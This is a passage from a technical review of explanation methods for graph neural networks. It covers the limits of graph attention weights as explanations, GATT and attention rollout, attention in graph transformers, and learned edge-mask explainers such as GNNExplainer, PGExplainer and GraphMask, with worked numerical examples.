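which does not depend on $v$. Every node leaves the first layer with the same vector, so the same argument applies to the second layer and to all later ones. Using several heads doesn't help, and neither does a better scoring function, because any weighted mean of identical vectors is that same vector.

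A standard GAT therefore cannot learn labels that depend only on a node's position in the graph when every node starts with the same features. Sum aggregation can, because the sum depends on the number of neighbours. In Schnake and colleagues' hub task, where every feature was 1, a GAT would have computed the same vector for every node in both classes of graph. One remedy is to supply each node's degree as a feature, as *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) did for a triangle-counting task.

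Without such a remedy, the attention weights differ between edges only because the nodes have different numbers of neighbours, and removing an edge has no effect as long as each node keeps at least one input. On synthetic benchmarks with constant features, the ATT baseline's scores then come from a model that could not have learned the labels.

### The same ranking at every node

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a further limit in the original GAT's scoring function. Splitting $\mathbf a$ into a half for the receiver and a half for the sender turns the raw score into

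$$e_{vu}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(p_v+s_u),\qquad p_v=\mathbf a_1^\top Wh_v,\quad s_u=\mathbf a_2^\top Wh_u.$$

At a given node $v$, the term $p_v$ is the same for all neighbours. LeakyReLU and softmax preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_u$ has the largest weight. If two nodes share the neighbours X and Y, and X has the larger weight at one node, it also has the larger weight at the other. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

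The receiver can only change how much the weights differ. Suppose three senders have $s_u$ equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a receiver with $p_v=0$, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are the same at a receiver with $p_v=5$, because all the sums $s_u+p_v$ are positive and the common term cancels in the softmax. At a receiver with $p_v=-3$, all the sums are negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks them to a fifth of their size and the weights move closer together, to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

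Campagne and colleagues observed this cancellation in a fitted GAT. In one of their graphs, ten of the twelve regions were connected to all the others, and the model gave these ten receivers the same weights to within $4\times10^{-8}$ on every test day. Each of these weights depends only on the sender, although a map of them appears to show relations between pairs of regions.

GATv2, the variant that Brody and colleagues propose, applies $\mathbf a$ after the nonlinear function instead of before it:

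$$e_{vu}=\mathbf a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v\,\|\,h_u]\big)$$

The receiver's and sender's features can now interact in the score. Suppose each node has one feature, $W$ produces the two differences $h_v-h_u$ and $h_u-h_v$, and both entries of $\mathbf a$ are −1. With a negative slope of 0.2, the score is $-0.8\,|h_v-h_u|$, which is highest for the neighbour most similar to the receiver. A receiver with feature 1 gives the most weight to a neighbour with feature 1, and a receiver with feature 5 gives the most weight to a neighbour with feature 5. A single head of the original GAT cannot produce this pattern.

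Brody and colleagues tested the difference on a lookup task. Each "key" node has a letter and a number, each "query" node has only a letter, and every query is connected to every key. The model must predict the number paired with each query's letter. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. In their example with ten queries, it gave the same key the largest weight for every query. With eight heads, the GAT fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head, even with 100 keys.

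The limit applies to each head separately. Different heads can favour different senders, so an average over heads may rank the same neighbours differently at different nodes. A GATv2 can also learn nearly static attention. In the model Campagne and colleagues trained on their dense graph, the sender's identity explained 94% of the variance in the corrected weights. A GATv2 weight is still a coefficient in a weighted mean, so the removal formula above applies to it too.

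### Whether training finds the useful neighbours

In a citation network, a useful neighbour is arguably one that shares the target node's topic. In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) worked out when attention can identify such neighbours. They studied random graphs with two classes of nodes. Each node's features equal its class mean plus Gaussian noise, and the probability that two nodes are connected depends on whether they share a class.

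When the class means are far apart relative to the noise, a two-layer scoring function can give nearly all the weight to same-class neighbours, but then a linear classifier can identify every node's class from its own features alone. When the noise is comparable to the distance between the means, no scoring function can reliably distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes. For example, if each class mean lies one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, a bound that Fountoulakis and colleagues proved implies that attention misclassifies at least 5% of the edges between classes. They also showed that in the original GAT with bounded parameters, most weights stay within a constant factor of the uniform weight.

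The original GAT fails to separate the edges even when the means are far apart, because its score adds a separate term for each node. This is also why its attention is static. Whether two nodes share a class depends on the combination of their features, which such a sum cannot represent. A GAT head can give more weight to senders from class 1, but it then does so at receivers in class 0 as well.

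These results describe what attention could do, because Fountoulakis and colleagues set the attention parameters by formula in their experiments instead of training them. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (Kim and Oh, 2022) examined trained models. It compared the attention weights at each node with an ideal distribution that puts equal weight on all inputs with the node's label and none on the rest. The mismatch was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

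On the citation networks, the mismatch for a trained GAT was similar to that for uniform weights. Kim and Oh conclude that the trained attention was close to uniform, which agrees with an earlier analysis of its entropy. An explanation that ranks neighbours by these weights would therefore depend on small differences between them. Kim and Oh also tested attention based on the dot product of the two nodes' vectors, as in language models. It concentrated on fewer neighbours but matched the labels worse in the last layer, so more concentrated weights are not necessarily more informative.

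Both studies use shared labels as the standard, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

Knyazev and colleagues judged attention by a more direct standard, although they studied attention over the nodes of a whole graph, not over edges. In one task, the model counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones, so only the green nodes matter. Attention trained without supervision often ranked the nodes wrongly. Four models had average AUCs between 0.67 and 0.79 for identifying the green nodes, with large differences between runs. In models without learned attention, deleting one node at a time and measuring the change in the prediction gave an AUC of at least 0.99. Deletion had a much smaller advantage on the task of counting triangles.

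A model can also predict well on graphs like those it was trained on even when its attention weights identify the relevant nodes poorly. One of the four models was right on every test graph of the size it was trained on, although its attention AUC averaged only 0.79 over all the test graphs. On larger graphs its accuracy fell to 11%.

Knyazev and colleagues trace much of the problem to the attention mechanism's random starting values. The gradient for a node's features is multiplied by the node's attention weight, so a node that starts with a small weight has little influence on training. The rest of the network adapts to the nodes that already have large weights, so the initial error can persist. In their experiments, models with badly initialised attention never recovered. GATs also multiply messages by attention weights, so they may have the same problem, but Knyazev and colleagues did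 not test this.

### Whether the weights match effects on the prediction

*Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights don't reliably show which inputs a model's prediction depends on. Much of the evidence comes from language models, for which Jain and Wallace (2019) introduced two kinds of test in *Attention is not Explanation*. First, they compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. The weights correlated only weakly with these two measures, although the measures agreed well with each other. Second, they shuffled the weights or searched for very different ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. If such weights exist, it is hard to argue that the original ones are the reason for the prediction.

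In the example at the start of this section, the messages were 1, 4 and −2. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 also give a mean of 1, although they exclude the neighbour that originally had the largest weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this kind of search detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them and chooses new weights separately for each input. The trained model might be unable to produce those weights. The objection is stronger for a GAT than for a more flexible attention mechanism, because one set of parameters has to rank senders consistently across the whole graph. According to *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the criteria. Their own criteria include how well a model performs with uniform weights and how much the weights vary between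 training runs.

Brody and colleagues compared attention models with GraphSAGE, which gives all neighbours equal weight. GraphSAGE did better than both GAT and GATv2 on their two link-prediction datasets, though its margin over GATv2 on one of them was only 0.11 points. When attention does not improve accuracy, there is less reason to expect its weights to reveal what the task requires. The weights may still affect the predictions of a particular trained GAT, which one can check by replacing them with uniform weights and rerunning the model.

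In the French load models, different weights gave similar performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection does not apply here, because each trained model computed its own weights. Campagne and colleagues gave the attention mechanism an extra input, a measure of how similar two regions' load curves are. The weights became specific to each pair of regions and closely followed this measure, with rank correlations of 0.85 for GAT and 0.81 for GATv2. The forecast error hardly changed, from 1,155 to 1,157 megawatts for GAT and from 1,100 to 1,107 for GATv2. Each model's weights can still be faithful to that model, but they do not show which relations between regions the task requires.

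The same researchers also compared attention with a form of occlusion. They replaced one region's inputs with their average over the test year and measured how much the forecasts for its neighbours changed. This removes the region's information without deleting any edge. They used a GATv2 on a sparser graph of nearby regions and excluded regions with a single neighbour, whose share of the attention among neighbours is always 1. Over the remaining 24 directed edges, the rank correlation between attention and the change in forecasts was 0.69, after correcting both for the number of neighbours. It ranged from 0.26 in winter to 0.81 in summer.

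This is better agreement than the removal formula guarantees, and it may mean that the messages in this model differ from one another by similar amounts. But the comparison uses only the size of each change, so it could not detect the problem with signs. It also averages over a year of forecasts and three training runs, whereas an explanation usually concerns one prediction by one model. Between individual runs, the correlations were 0.93 to 0.97 for attention rankings and 0.03 to 0.89 for influence rankings, so two runs with nearly the same attention ranking could have almost unrelated influence rankings.

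## What averaging attention over layers and heads leaves out

A two-layer GAT with four heads per layer computes eight attention weights for every directed edge. The ATT baseline replaces them with their average. Even a single weight leaves out the content of the message, and averaging also discards which layer and head each weight came from.

### One path, two targets

Suppose a two-layer GAT with self-loops, one head and equal raw scores runs on the path A – B – C. Counting self-loops, A and C each have two inputs and B has three, so each attention weight is 1/2 into A or C and 1/3 into B. The weights are the same in both layers, so averaging over layers does not change them.

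Suppose we want to explain the prediction for A. An edge contributes only where it appears in A's computation tree, and each later layer multiplies its message by another weight. The edge B → A appears in the second layer with weight 1/2. It also appears in the first layer, where its message reaches A and then passes through A's self-loop in the second layer, so its weight is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. The edge's total weight is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

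| Directed edge | Averaged attention | Weight arriving at A | Weight arriving at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A → B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C → B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B → C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

For target A, the average ranks B → C joint first, although nothing sent along that edge can reach A within two layers. A message sent along C → B in the first layer can reach A, but the average for that edge also includes its second-layer weight, which affects only B's final vector. The prediction for A does not use that vector, so in a trained model the second-layer weight could be large or small without changing the prediction.

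The average also gives no extra credit to an edge that occurs several times in the tree. Edges near the target usually occur more often. Shin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an edge's distance from the target and its number of occurrences, and found −0.79 on Cora and −0.39 on Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers.

The average also leaves out what later layers do to a message. The edge C → B has a weight of 1/3 in the first layer, but the second layer passes only half of B's vector to A, so 1/6 of C's vector reaches A.

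The averaged scores are the same for both targets, while the weights that arrive at A and at C are mirror images. Ying and colleagues raised this objection against their own baseline.

### Heads, directions and a software default

Suppose one head gives two neighbours the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both neighbours average 0.5. If the next layer's weight matrix uses only the first head's output, the first neighbour has nine times the weight of the second, but this can't be seen from the average. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) makes the same objection for transformers: a simple average distorts the result because heads differ in importance.

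The attention explainer in PyTorch Geometric takes the maximum attention weight by default, not the average (PyTorch Geometric, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.AttentionExplainer*). It takes the maximum over heads and then over layers (PyTorch Geometric, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*). With the two heads above, both neighbours would score 0.9. One large weight gives an edge a high score, even if the weight comes from a layer where the edge cannot reach the target. A study that uses the default setting is therefore not using the ATT baseline of Ying and colleagues, which requires the setting "mean".

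For node-level tasks, the explainer also masks edges outside the target's neighbourhood, but the scores inside it still do not depend on the target. Self-loops that a layer adds get no score, because the code cuts the list of weights to the length of the original edge list.

The explainer scores each direction of an edge separately, so a user who wants one score per undirected edge has to combine the two. On the path, averaging the directions gives both A – B and B – C a score of 0.42, which makes the near and far edges look equally important for A. Summing the weights that arrive at A instead gives 0.92 and 0.17.

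### Multiplying by the later weights

Shin and colleagues turned this calculation into an attribution method called GATT. For each occurrence of an edge in the target's computation tree, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the later weights on the way to the target. It then adds the products.

Their example comes from a trained two-layer GAT. An edge into the target has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the target's self-loop has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. The GATT score is

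$$0.25+0.9\times 0.25=0.475,$$

while the plain average is $(0.9+0.25)/2=0.575$. The difference is larger than it looks, because GATT adds over layers and the baseline averages. On the scale of the average, the GATT score is about 0.24. The first-layer weight of 0.9 dominates the average, although only a quarter of that message gets through the second layer.

The same score has a matrix form, which avoids building the tree. Write $P^{(\ell)}$ for the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, with $\alpha_{vu}$ in row $v$ and column $u$. For target $t$, the score of the edge $u\to v$ is

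$$\phi_t(u\to v)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big[P^{(L)}P^{(L-1)}\cdots P^{(\ell+1)}\big]_{tv}\;P^{(\ell)}_{vu}.$$

The bracket sums over all routes from $v$ to $t$ through the remaining layers. For the last layer, no matrices remain, so the bracket is the identity matrix and a last-layer weight counts only if $v$ is the target. Every row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so the scores of all edges, including self-loops, add up to $L$.

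GATT needs no training and no random seed. It took 924 seconds to explain 10,000 nodes of Arxiv, while a plain gradient took 232 seconds and the learned explainer of Luo and colleagues took almost 15 hours.

### The faithfulness test

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on seven datasets: four citation networks and three networks of university web pages. They picked 100 target nodes at random in each. For every edge that affects a target, they reduced the attention on that edge alone and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They correlated these drops with the edge scores. The Pearson correlations on Cora were as follows:

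| Model | GATT | Averaged attention |
|---|---|---|
| GAT, 2 layers | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| GAT, 3 layers | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| GATv2, 2 layers | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GATv2, 3 layers | 0.17 | 0.02 |

For two-layer GATs, GATT had a correlation between 0.69 and 0.88 on all seven datasets, while averaged attention had one between 0.08 and 0.37. The researchers extended GATT to graph classification by summing its scores over all target nodes. On a dataset of molecules, they measured how well the scores predicted whether reducing an edge's attention would change the predicted class. GATT had an AUC of 0.87, and averaged attention had an AUC of 0.47, slightly below chance.

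The correlations for GATv2 are so low that GATT's scores are a poor guide to the size of an edge's effect in that model. They do identify the few edges that can change the predicted class, with an AUC of 0.96 on Cora for two layers, compared with 0.62 for averaged attention. Shin and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the architecture. A GAT ranks senders in the same order at every receiver, which they argue makes its weights more predictable than those of GATv2. Correlations on Cora were similarly weak for SuperGAT, another attention model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.17.

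Even for GAT, the Pearson correlation depends heavily on the edges with the largest effects. On Arxiv, the two-layer model had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 but a Spearman rank correlation of 0.26. GATT scores were accurate for identifying the most influential edges but poor for ranking the rest.

To see which part of the method matters, the researchers tested two variants. One sums the edge's weights over all its occurrences without multiplying by later weights. The other multiplies by them but averages over the occurrences instead of summing.

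| GAT | GATT | No later weights | Average over occurrences | Averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 layers | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 layers | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Pubmed, 2 layers | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 layers | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

In a two-layer tree, a directed edge occurs at most once per layer. Apart from a constant factor, the variant without later weights therefore differs from averaged attention only by omitting the second-layer weights of edges that do not lead into the target. That omission alone raised the correlation on Cora from 0.18 to 0.77. Most of the improvement in two-layer models thus comes from counting each edge's weights only in the layers that matter for that edge. Multiplying by later weights makes a larger difference in three-layer models, where some messages pass through two further layers.

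### How much of this is due to attention

Shin and colleagues conclude that GNNs with attention are "indeed highly explainable" if one adjusts the weights this way. The results support a weaker conclusion, partly because GATT would produce sensible-looking scores even if the model had learned nothing about which neighbours to select.

With equal attention weights, GATT gives A – B a score of 11/12 and B – C a score of 1/6. These match the random-walk scores derived earlier for a network that averages over neighbours, and they depend only on the shape of the graph. Kim and Oh found that trained GATs on citation networks have close to uniform attention, so GATT's scores on Cora may depend mostly on distance and node degree.

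Shin and colleagues computed GATT on three-layer GATs with four heads per layer, using one head from each layer and trying different combinations. The correlation hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0003 on three citation networks. They infer that the heads have similar weights, as they would if attention were nearly uniform. Replacing every weight with its uniform value would show how much the trained weights add to GATT, but the published comparisons use only trained weights and random scores.

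The way the test reduces attention is also a problem. Deleting an edge can create an input unlike the training data, so Shin and colleagues set the edge's raw score to zero before the softmax. The neighbour still receives some weight, because the softmax exponentiates zero to 1. In the earlier example with raw scores 1.1, 0 and 0 and messages 1, 4 and −2, setting the first score to zero makes all three weights 1/3, and the weighted mean stays at 1. The other two scores are already zero, so the test would measure no effect for any of the three edges, although deleting the second or the third changes the output by 0.75.

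Setting a negative raw score to zero increases the edge's weight. This might contribute to the low GATv2 correlations if that model's raw scores are more often close to zero or negative. The test measures the response to a change in attention, so it can't show that attention-based scores predict the response to a change in the graph.

The products also leave out what the edges carry. Suppose a GAT has one head, no nonlinear function between layers and fixed attention weights. The contribution of an edge in layer $\ell$ is then

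$$\big[P^{(L)}\cdots P^{(\ell+1)}\big]_{tv}\;P^{(\ell)}_{vu}\;m_u^{(\ell)},$$

where $m_u^{(\ell)}$ is the sender's vector after all the remaining weight matrices, measured in the direction of the output. GATT is this expression with $m_u^{(\ell)}$ set to 1 everywhere, summed over layers. In other words, it is the mask gradient of a linear network in which every node sends the same message.

For a one-layer model, GATT is the attention weight, and with more layers it still has no sign. It gives the same explanation for every class, because the attention weights don't depend on which output we are explaining. GATT also does better than averaged attention on planted motifs, but those benchmarks don't test for signs.

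*DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the message content by splitting every node's vector into a part from a chosen group of nodes and a part from the rest. It carries both parts through each layer, so they always add up to the model's actual vectors. In a GAT, it also splits the attention coefficients, using a proportional rule that is a convention rather than something the model determines. The resulting scores are for groups of nodes rather than edges.

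### Rollout and gradient-weighted attention in transformers

Researchers who study transformers met the same problem earlier. Each token in a transformer (a word or a patch of an image) can attend to every other token, much as in a GAT on a graph where all nodes are neighbours. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. A transformer layer also adds each token's previous vector to the output of attention, so before multiplying they replace each attention matrix $P$ by $0.5P+0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

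Rollout scores input tokens, while GATT scores edges. The two agree in a GAT without skip connections, where summing GATT's first-layer terms over all edges that leave node $u$ gives the entry for $u$ and the target in the plain product of the attention matrices.

In a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all six layers. However, the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69. On a sentiment task with another model, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so multiplying the matrices made little difference.

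More recent results are also mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied a deletion test, where lower scores are better, to an image transformer. Rollout scored 0.21 and the last layer's attention scored 0.37, but a method that perturbs the image did better than both on a second dataset. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified".

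Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point out that multiplying the attention matrices of many layers can make the rows of the product nearly identical, so the scores hardly depend on the target. This effect grew stronger with each layer in their transformers, which predict a person's age from blood measurements and similar variables. They use rollout to study how attention spreads information, not as a faithful attribution, because rollout leaves out the value projections, normalisation and feed-forward layers.

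GATT also multiplies attention matrices, so depth can weaken its dependence on the target. On the path A–B–C with equal attention, the rows of the product for A and C differ in half of their weight after one layer but only 3% after five. Most GNNs are too shallow for this to matter much.

Gradients can supply the message content and the dependence on the class. Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the chosen class's output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, average over heads, and combine the layers by matrix multiplication, as in rollout. The derivative is the message times the output's sensitivity at the receiver, so in a GAT, the signed product is the mask gradient for that edge and layer. It therefore shows whether the edge raises or lowers the class's output and how much the head matters, but the method discards the negative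 values.

Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* that the final matrix multiplication is a mistake, because the derivative for an early layer already includes the later layers' full effect on the message. In their three-layer linear example, the products of weight and gradient add up to the model's output, 0.0955, in every layer. He, Mishne and colleagues proved the same layerwise property for edge gradients.

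Multiplying the products across layers counts the second layer's factor of 1/2 twice on the path C → B → A. With all messages equal to 1, the first-layer product for C → B is 1/6, which already includes that factor. Multiplying it by the second-layer product for B → A, which is 1/2, gives 1/12. For a GAT, adding the products over layers avoids this error and gives the ordinary mask gradient, and this requires no separate theory of attention.

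### Attention in graph transformers

A graph transformer lets nodes attend to one another even if no edge joins them. It therefore assigns attention weights to pairs of nodes, and most of these pairs have no edge to explain.

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, averaged attention over heads and multiplied it across layers in models with one or two of each. They kept only the large values and compared the result with the real edges of seven datasets. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of real edges found with the share of found edges that are real. The score was always below 4% in models with unrestricted attention, compared with 28% to 86% in models with a built-in preference for nearby nodes.

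The low match means it would be a mistake to read the unrestricted models' attention as a ranking of the graph's edges. That attention may still be useful, since on the university web pages these models were more accurate than models that could attend only to neighbours. On these and similar datasets, models with and without the preference for nearby nodes reached comparable accuracy with very different attention patterns, much as the French load models did.

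The unrestricted models also had a few "reference nodes" that received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the model classifies nodes by comparing them with these references. But a node that sends the same message with the same weight to every other node adds the same vector to each of them, which may not help distinguish the classes. Their product of attention matrices also leaves out the skip connections, which add a node's previous vector to its new input at each layer. Removing the reference nodes' messages and rerunning the model would test their suggestion more directly than examining the weights.

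## What learned explainers optimise, and how that depends on gradients

Gradients and attention weights come from a model's ordinary computation. A learned explainer instead optimises an edge mask to preserve the prediction while keeping few edges. It uses gradient descent, so every step computes edge gradients, but on a graph with partly masked edges.

GNNExplainer (Ying et al.) optimises a separate mask for each prediction. PGExplainer (Luo et al.) and GraphMask (*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*) each train a small network that produces masks for many predictions.

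### GNNExplainer

Ideally, GNNExplainer would find the small subgraph that makes the model most certain of its prediction. The number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges, so the method uses continuous mask values instead. Each edge $e$ has a value $\omega_e$ between 0 and 1, computed by applying a sigmoid to a real number $M_e$. The method adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\log p+\alpha\sum_e\omega_e+\beta\,H(\omega),$$

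where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class on the masked graph. The second term penalises large explanations. In the third, $H$ is the average entropy of the mask values, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so this term favours clear decisions. Ying and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005 and ran Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, for 100 to 300 steps. They then applied a threshold and kept the edges that were still connected to the target.

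If the model is a binary classifier with logit $z$ for the predicted class, the slope of this loss for one edge is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\omega_e}=-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega_e}+\alpha+\beta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\omega_e}.$$

The derivative of $z$ with respect to an edge's mask value is the edge gradient at the current mask values. A step raises the mask value if this gradient is positive and large enough to outweigh the size penalty. The values start near 0.5, where the entropy term is flat, so the edge gradients and $\alpha$ determine the first step. The entropy term then pushes each value further in the direction it has already moved.

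Taking many steps lets GNNExplainer respond to combinations of edges, which a single gradient can miss. For the redundant pair from earlier, with output $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, both gradients and both removal effects are zero on the full graph. However, if the mask values add up to less than 1, the ReLU is active and both gradients are 1. Sums above 1 increase the size penalty without changing the output, so the best masks satisfy $a+b=1$, and the entropy penalty favours setting one value to 1 and the other to 0. GNNExplainer can therefore detect that the prediction needs one of these edges, but it reports only one of them, and small random differences in the starting values can determine which.

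### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to start again for every prediction. PGExplainer trains a network once and can then score the edges for a new prediction directly. Its input is the vectors that the GNN has computed for the two ends of the edge and for the target $t$:

$$s_{uv}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([h_u\,\|\,h_v\,\|\,h_t]\big)$$

For graph classification, the method leaves out $h_t$. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes a mask value from it:

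$$\omega_{uv}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+s_{uv}}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close these values are to 0 or 1. For example, with $s_{uv}=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, the mask value is 0.88 if $\epsilon=0.5$ and 0.32 if $\epsilon=0.2$. The GNN then runs on the masked graph. The loss measures how much its output differs from the original prediction and adds the same size and entropy penalties as before.

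Training still uses edge gradients, which backpropagation computes at the sampled mask values, to update PGExplainer's shared parameters. One edge's score therefore reflects gradients from many edges and many predictions. For a given target, two edges whose endpoints have the same embeddings must get the same score, so PGExplainer cannot arbitrarily score one redundant neighbour above another if the GNN represents them identically.

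### GraphMask

GraphMask decides separately for each layer whether the model needs an edge's message. If it doesn't, the method replaces the message $m_{uv}$ with a learned baseline message $b$, which all edges in that layer share:

$$\tilde m_{uv}=g_{uv}\,m_{uv}+(1-g_{uv})\,b$$

A small network computes the gate $g_{uv}$ from the vectors at the two ends of the edge and the message itself. Training minimises the number of open gates, subject to a limit on how much the output may change. The gates are random during training and can be exactly 0, so gradient descent can be used for what is otherwise a yes-or-no decision.

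Deleting edges can make a GNN unstable if a node is left with far fewer neighbours than in training, and some edges may matter only for normalisation. Replacing a message with the baseline $b$ avoids this problem. Under mean aggregation with $d$ neighbours, replacing one message changes the node's mean by $(m_{uv}-b)/d$, which equals the raw gradient from earlier if $b$ is the mean message at that node.

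The gate network's only input is the information the GNN has when it computes the message. A gate therefore cannot depend on which node is being explained, unless the node vectors already contain this information. Ying and colleagues raised the same objection to attention weights. The objection does not apply to the question-answering model tested in the GraphMask paper, because that model adds the question to every node's features.

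On this three-layer model, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges and changed accuracy by only 0.4%. About half of the retained edges were in the first layer. This seems right, since dropping the whole first layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. GNNExplainer gave the first layer only 4.3% of its total score, and integrated gradients gave it 11.3%.

### Explanations that fit the prediction too well

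The GraphMask paper also tested these methods on a task with a known correct explanation. A central node has 6 to 12 edges of various colours, and a one-layer GNN predicts whether there are more edges of colour X than of colour Y. The trained model is always right, so it must use all edges of both colours and no others.

| Method | Share of selected edges that are relevant | Share of relevant edges selected |
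|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, gates optimised for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, shared gate network | 98.8% | 100% |

GNNExplainer found few of the relevant edges because its objective doesn't require them. If colour X wins, one edge of that colour is enough to reproduce the prediction, and if X does not win, an empty graph is enough. The paper calls this hindsight bias. A search that already knows the prediction can reproduce it with fewer edges than the model used.

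The shared gate network avoids the problem because it has to apply one rule to many graphs without access to the answers. Integrated gradients came fairly close to the gate network's performance without any training. Their main difficulty was that scores varied with the number of edges, so no single threshold worked for every graph.

When an explainer shares parameters, further training can make its explanations worse. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, trained PGExplainer and GraphMask on molecules whose mutagenic groups are known. In the first five to ten passes through the data, the explanations matched these groups well, although the loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the match much worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and point out that a user who doesn't know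 the correct explanations cannot tell when to stop. Part of the decline might also have occurred because the explainers found other features that the GNN uses.

### When the mask follows the sign of the gradient

He, Mishne and colleagues proved that the sign of an edge's gradient determines the mask value the search ends at, provided the sign is the same for every mask value between 0 and 1. Their result applies to a binary classifier with all masks but one fixed. If the edge's gradient is positive throughout that range, raising the mask value always raises the logit and the probability, so the best value without penalties is 1. If the gradient is negative throughout, the best value is 0.

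In a one-layer linear network with sum aggregation, the gradients are constant, so the result holds for all edges together. If four neighbours add 3, 1, 1 and −1 to the logit, the best mask is 1, 1, 1 and 0. The gradient shows that the first neighbour matters three times as much as the second, but the mask gives them equal weight. He, Mishne and colleagues suggest that this may be why plain gradients do better than GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

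The size penalty makes the magnitude of the gradient matter again. An edge keeps a high mask value only if $(1-p)$ times its gradient exceeds $\alpha$. With the first three neighbours present, the logit is 5 and $1-p$ is about 0.0067, so a penalty of $\alpha = 0.005$ lowers the mask value of any edge with a gradient below 0.75. This threshold rises as the model becomes more confident. It also depends on $\alpha$, so the same prediction can have a large or a small explanation.

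This may also explain the colour-counting result. Keeping every edge with a positive gradient would select all edges of the winning colour, which are at least half of the relevant edges. GNNExplainer selected only 16.8%, probably because a few edges already made the model confident and the penalty then removed the rest.

### Opposing edges and irrelevant edges

He, Mishne and colleagues tested their result on the earlier task of predicting whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours in a mostly grey graph. For a red prediction, GNNExplainer kept the edges to red neighbours and gave the edges to blue and grey neighbours values near zero. They compared its masks with the scores from a rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998.

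The mask values of the blue and grey edges reach zero for different reasons. Edges to blue nodes have negative gradients, so removing them makes the red prediction more certain. Edges to grey nodes have gradients close to zero, so their mask values would stay near the starting value of 0.5 if the size penalty didn't push them down. The final mask therefore doesn't distinguish edges that opposed the prediction from edges that were irrelevant.

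Running GNNExplainer again with blue as the target class solves this problem. The second mask keeps the edges to blue nodes, and subtracting it from the first gives scores that are positive for red, negative for blue and near zero for grey. These scores had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the plain gradients. The method works well here partly because every red or blue neighbour should count about equally, so the sign contains almost all the information. However, it takes two optimisations to recover what one backward pass had already provided. With three or more classes there is no single opposite class, so a user would have to choose which alternative to test.

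On the infection task, with a four-layer ReLU network, the average similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule was 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because He, Mishne and colleagues used 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. Adam rarely moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a mask value that starts at 0.5 would end between about 0.43 and 0.57, far from 0 or 1. Even a constant mask would have a similarity of 0.85 if 72% of the gradients were positive. On the red and blue task, they used a learning rate of 0.5, so the masks could converge.

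### How often the sign changes

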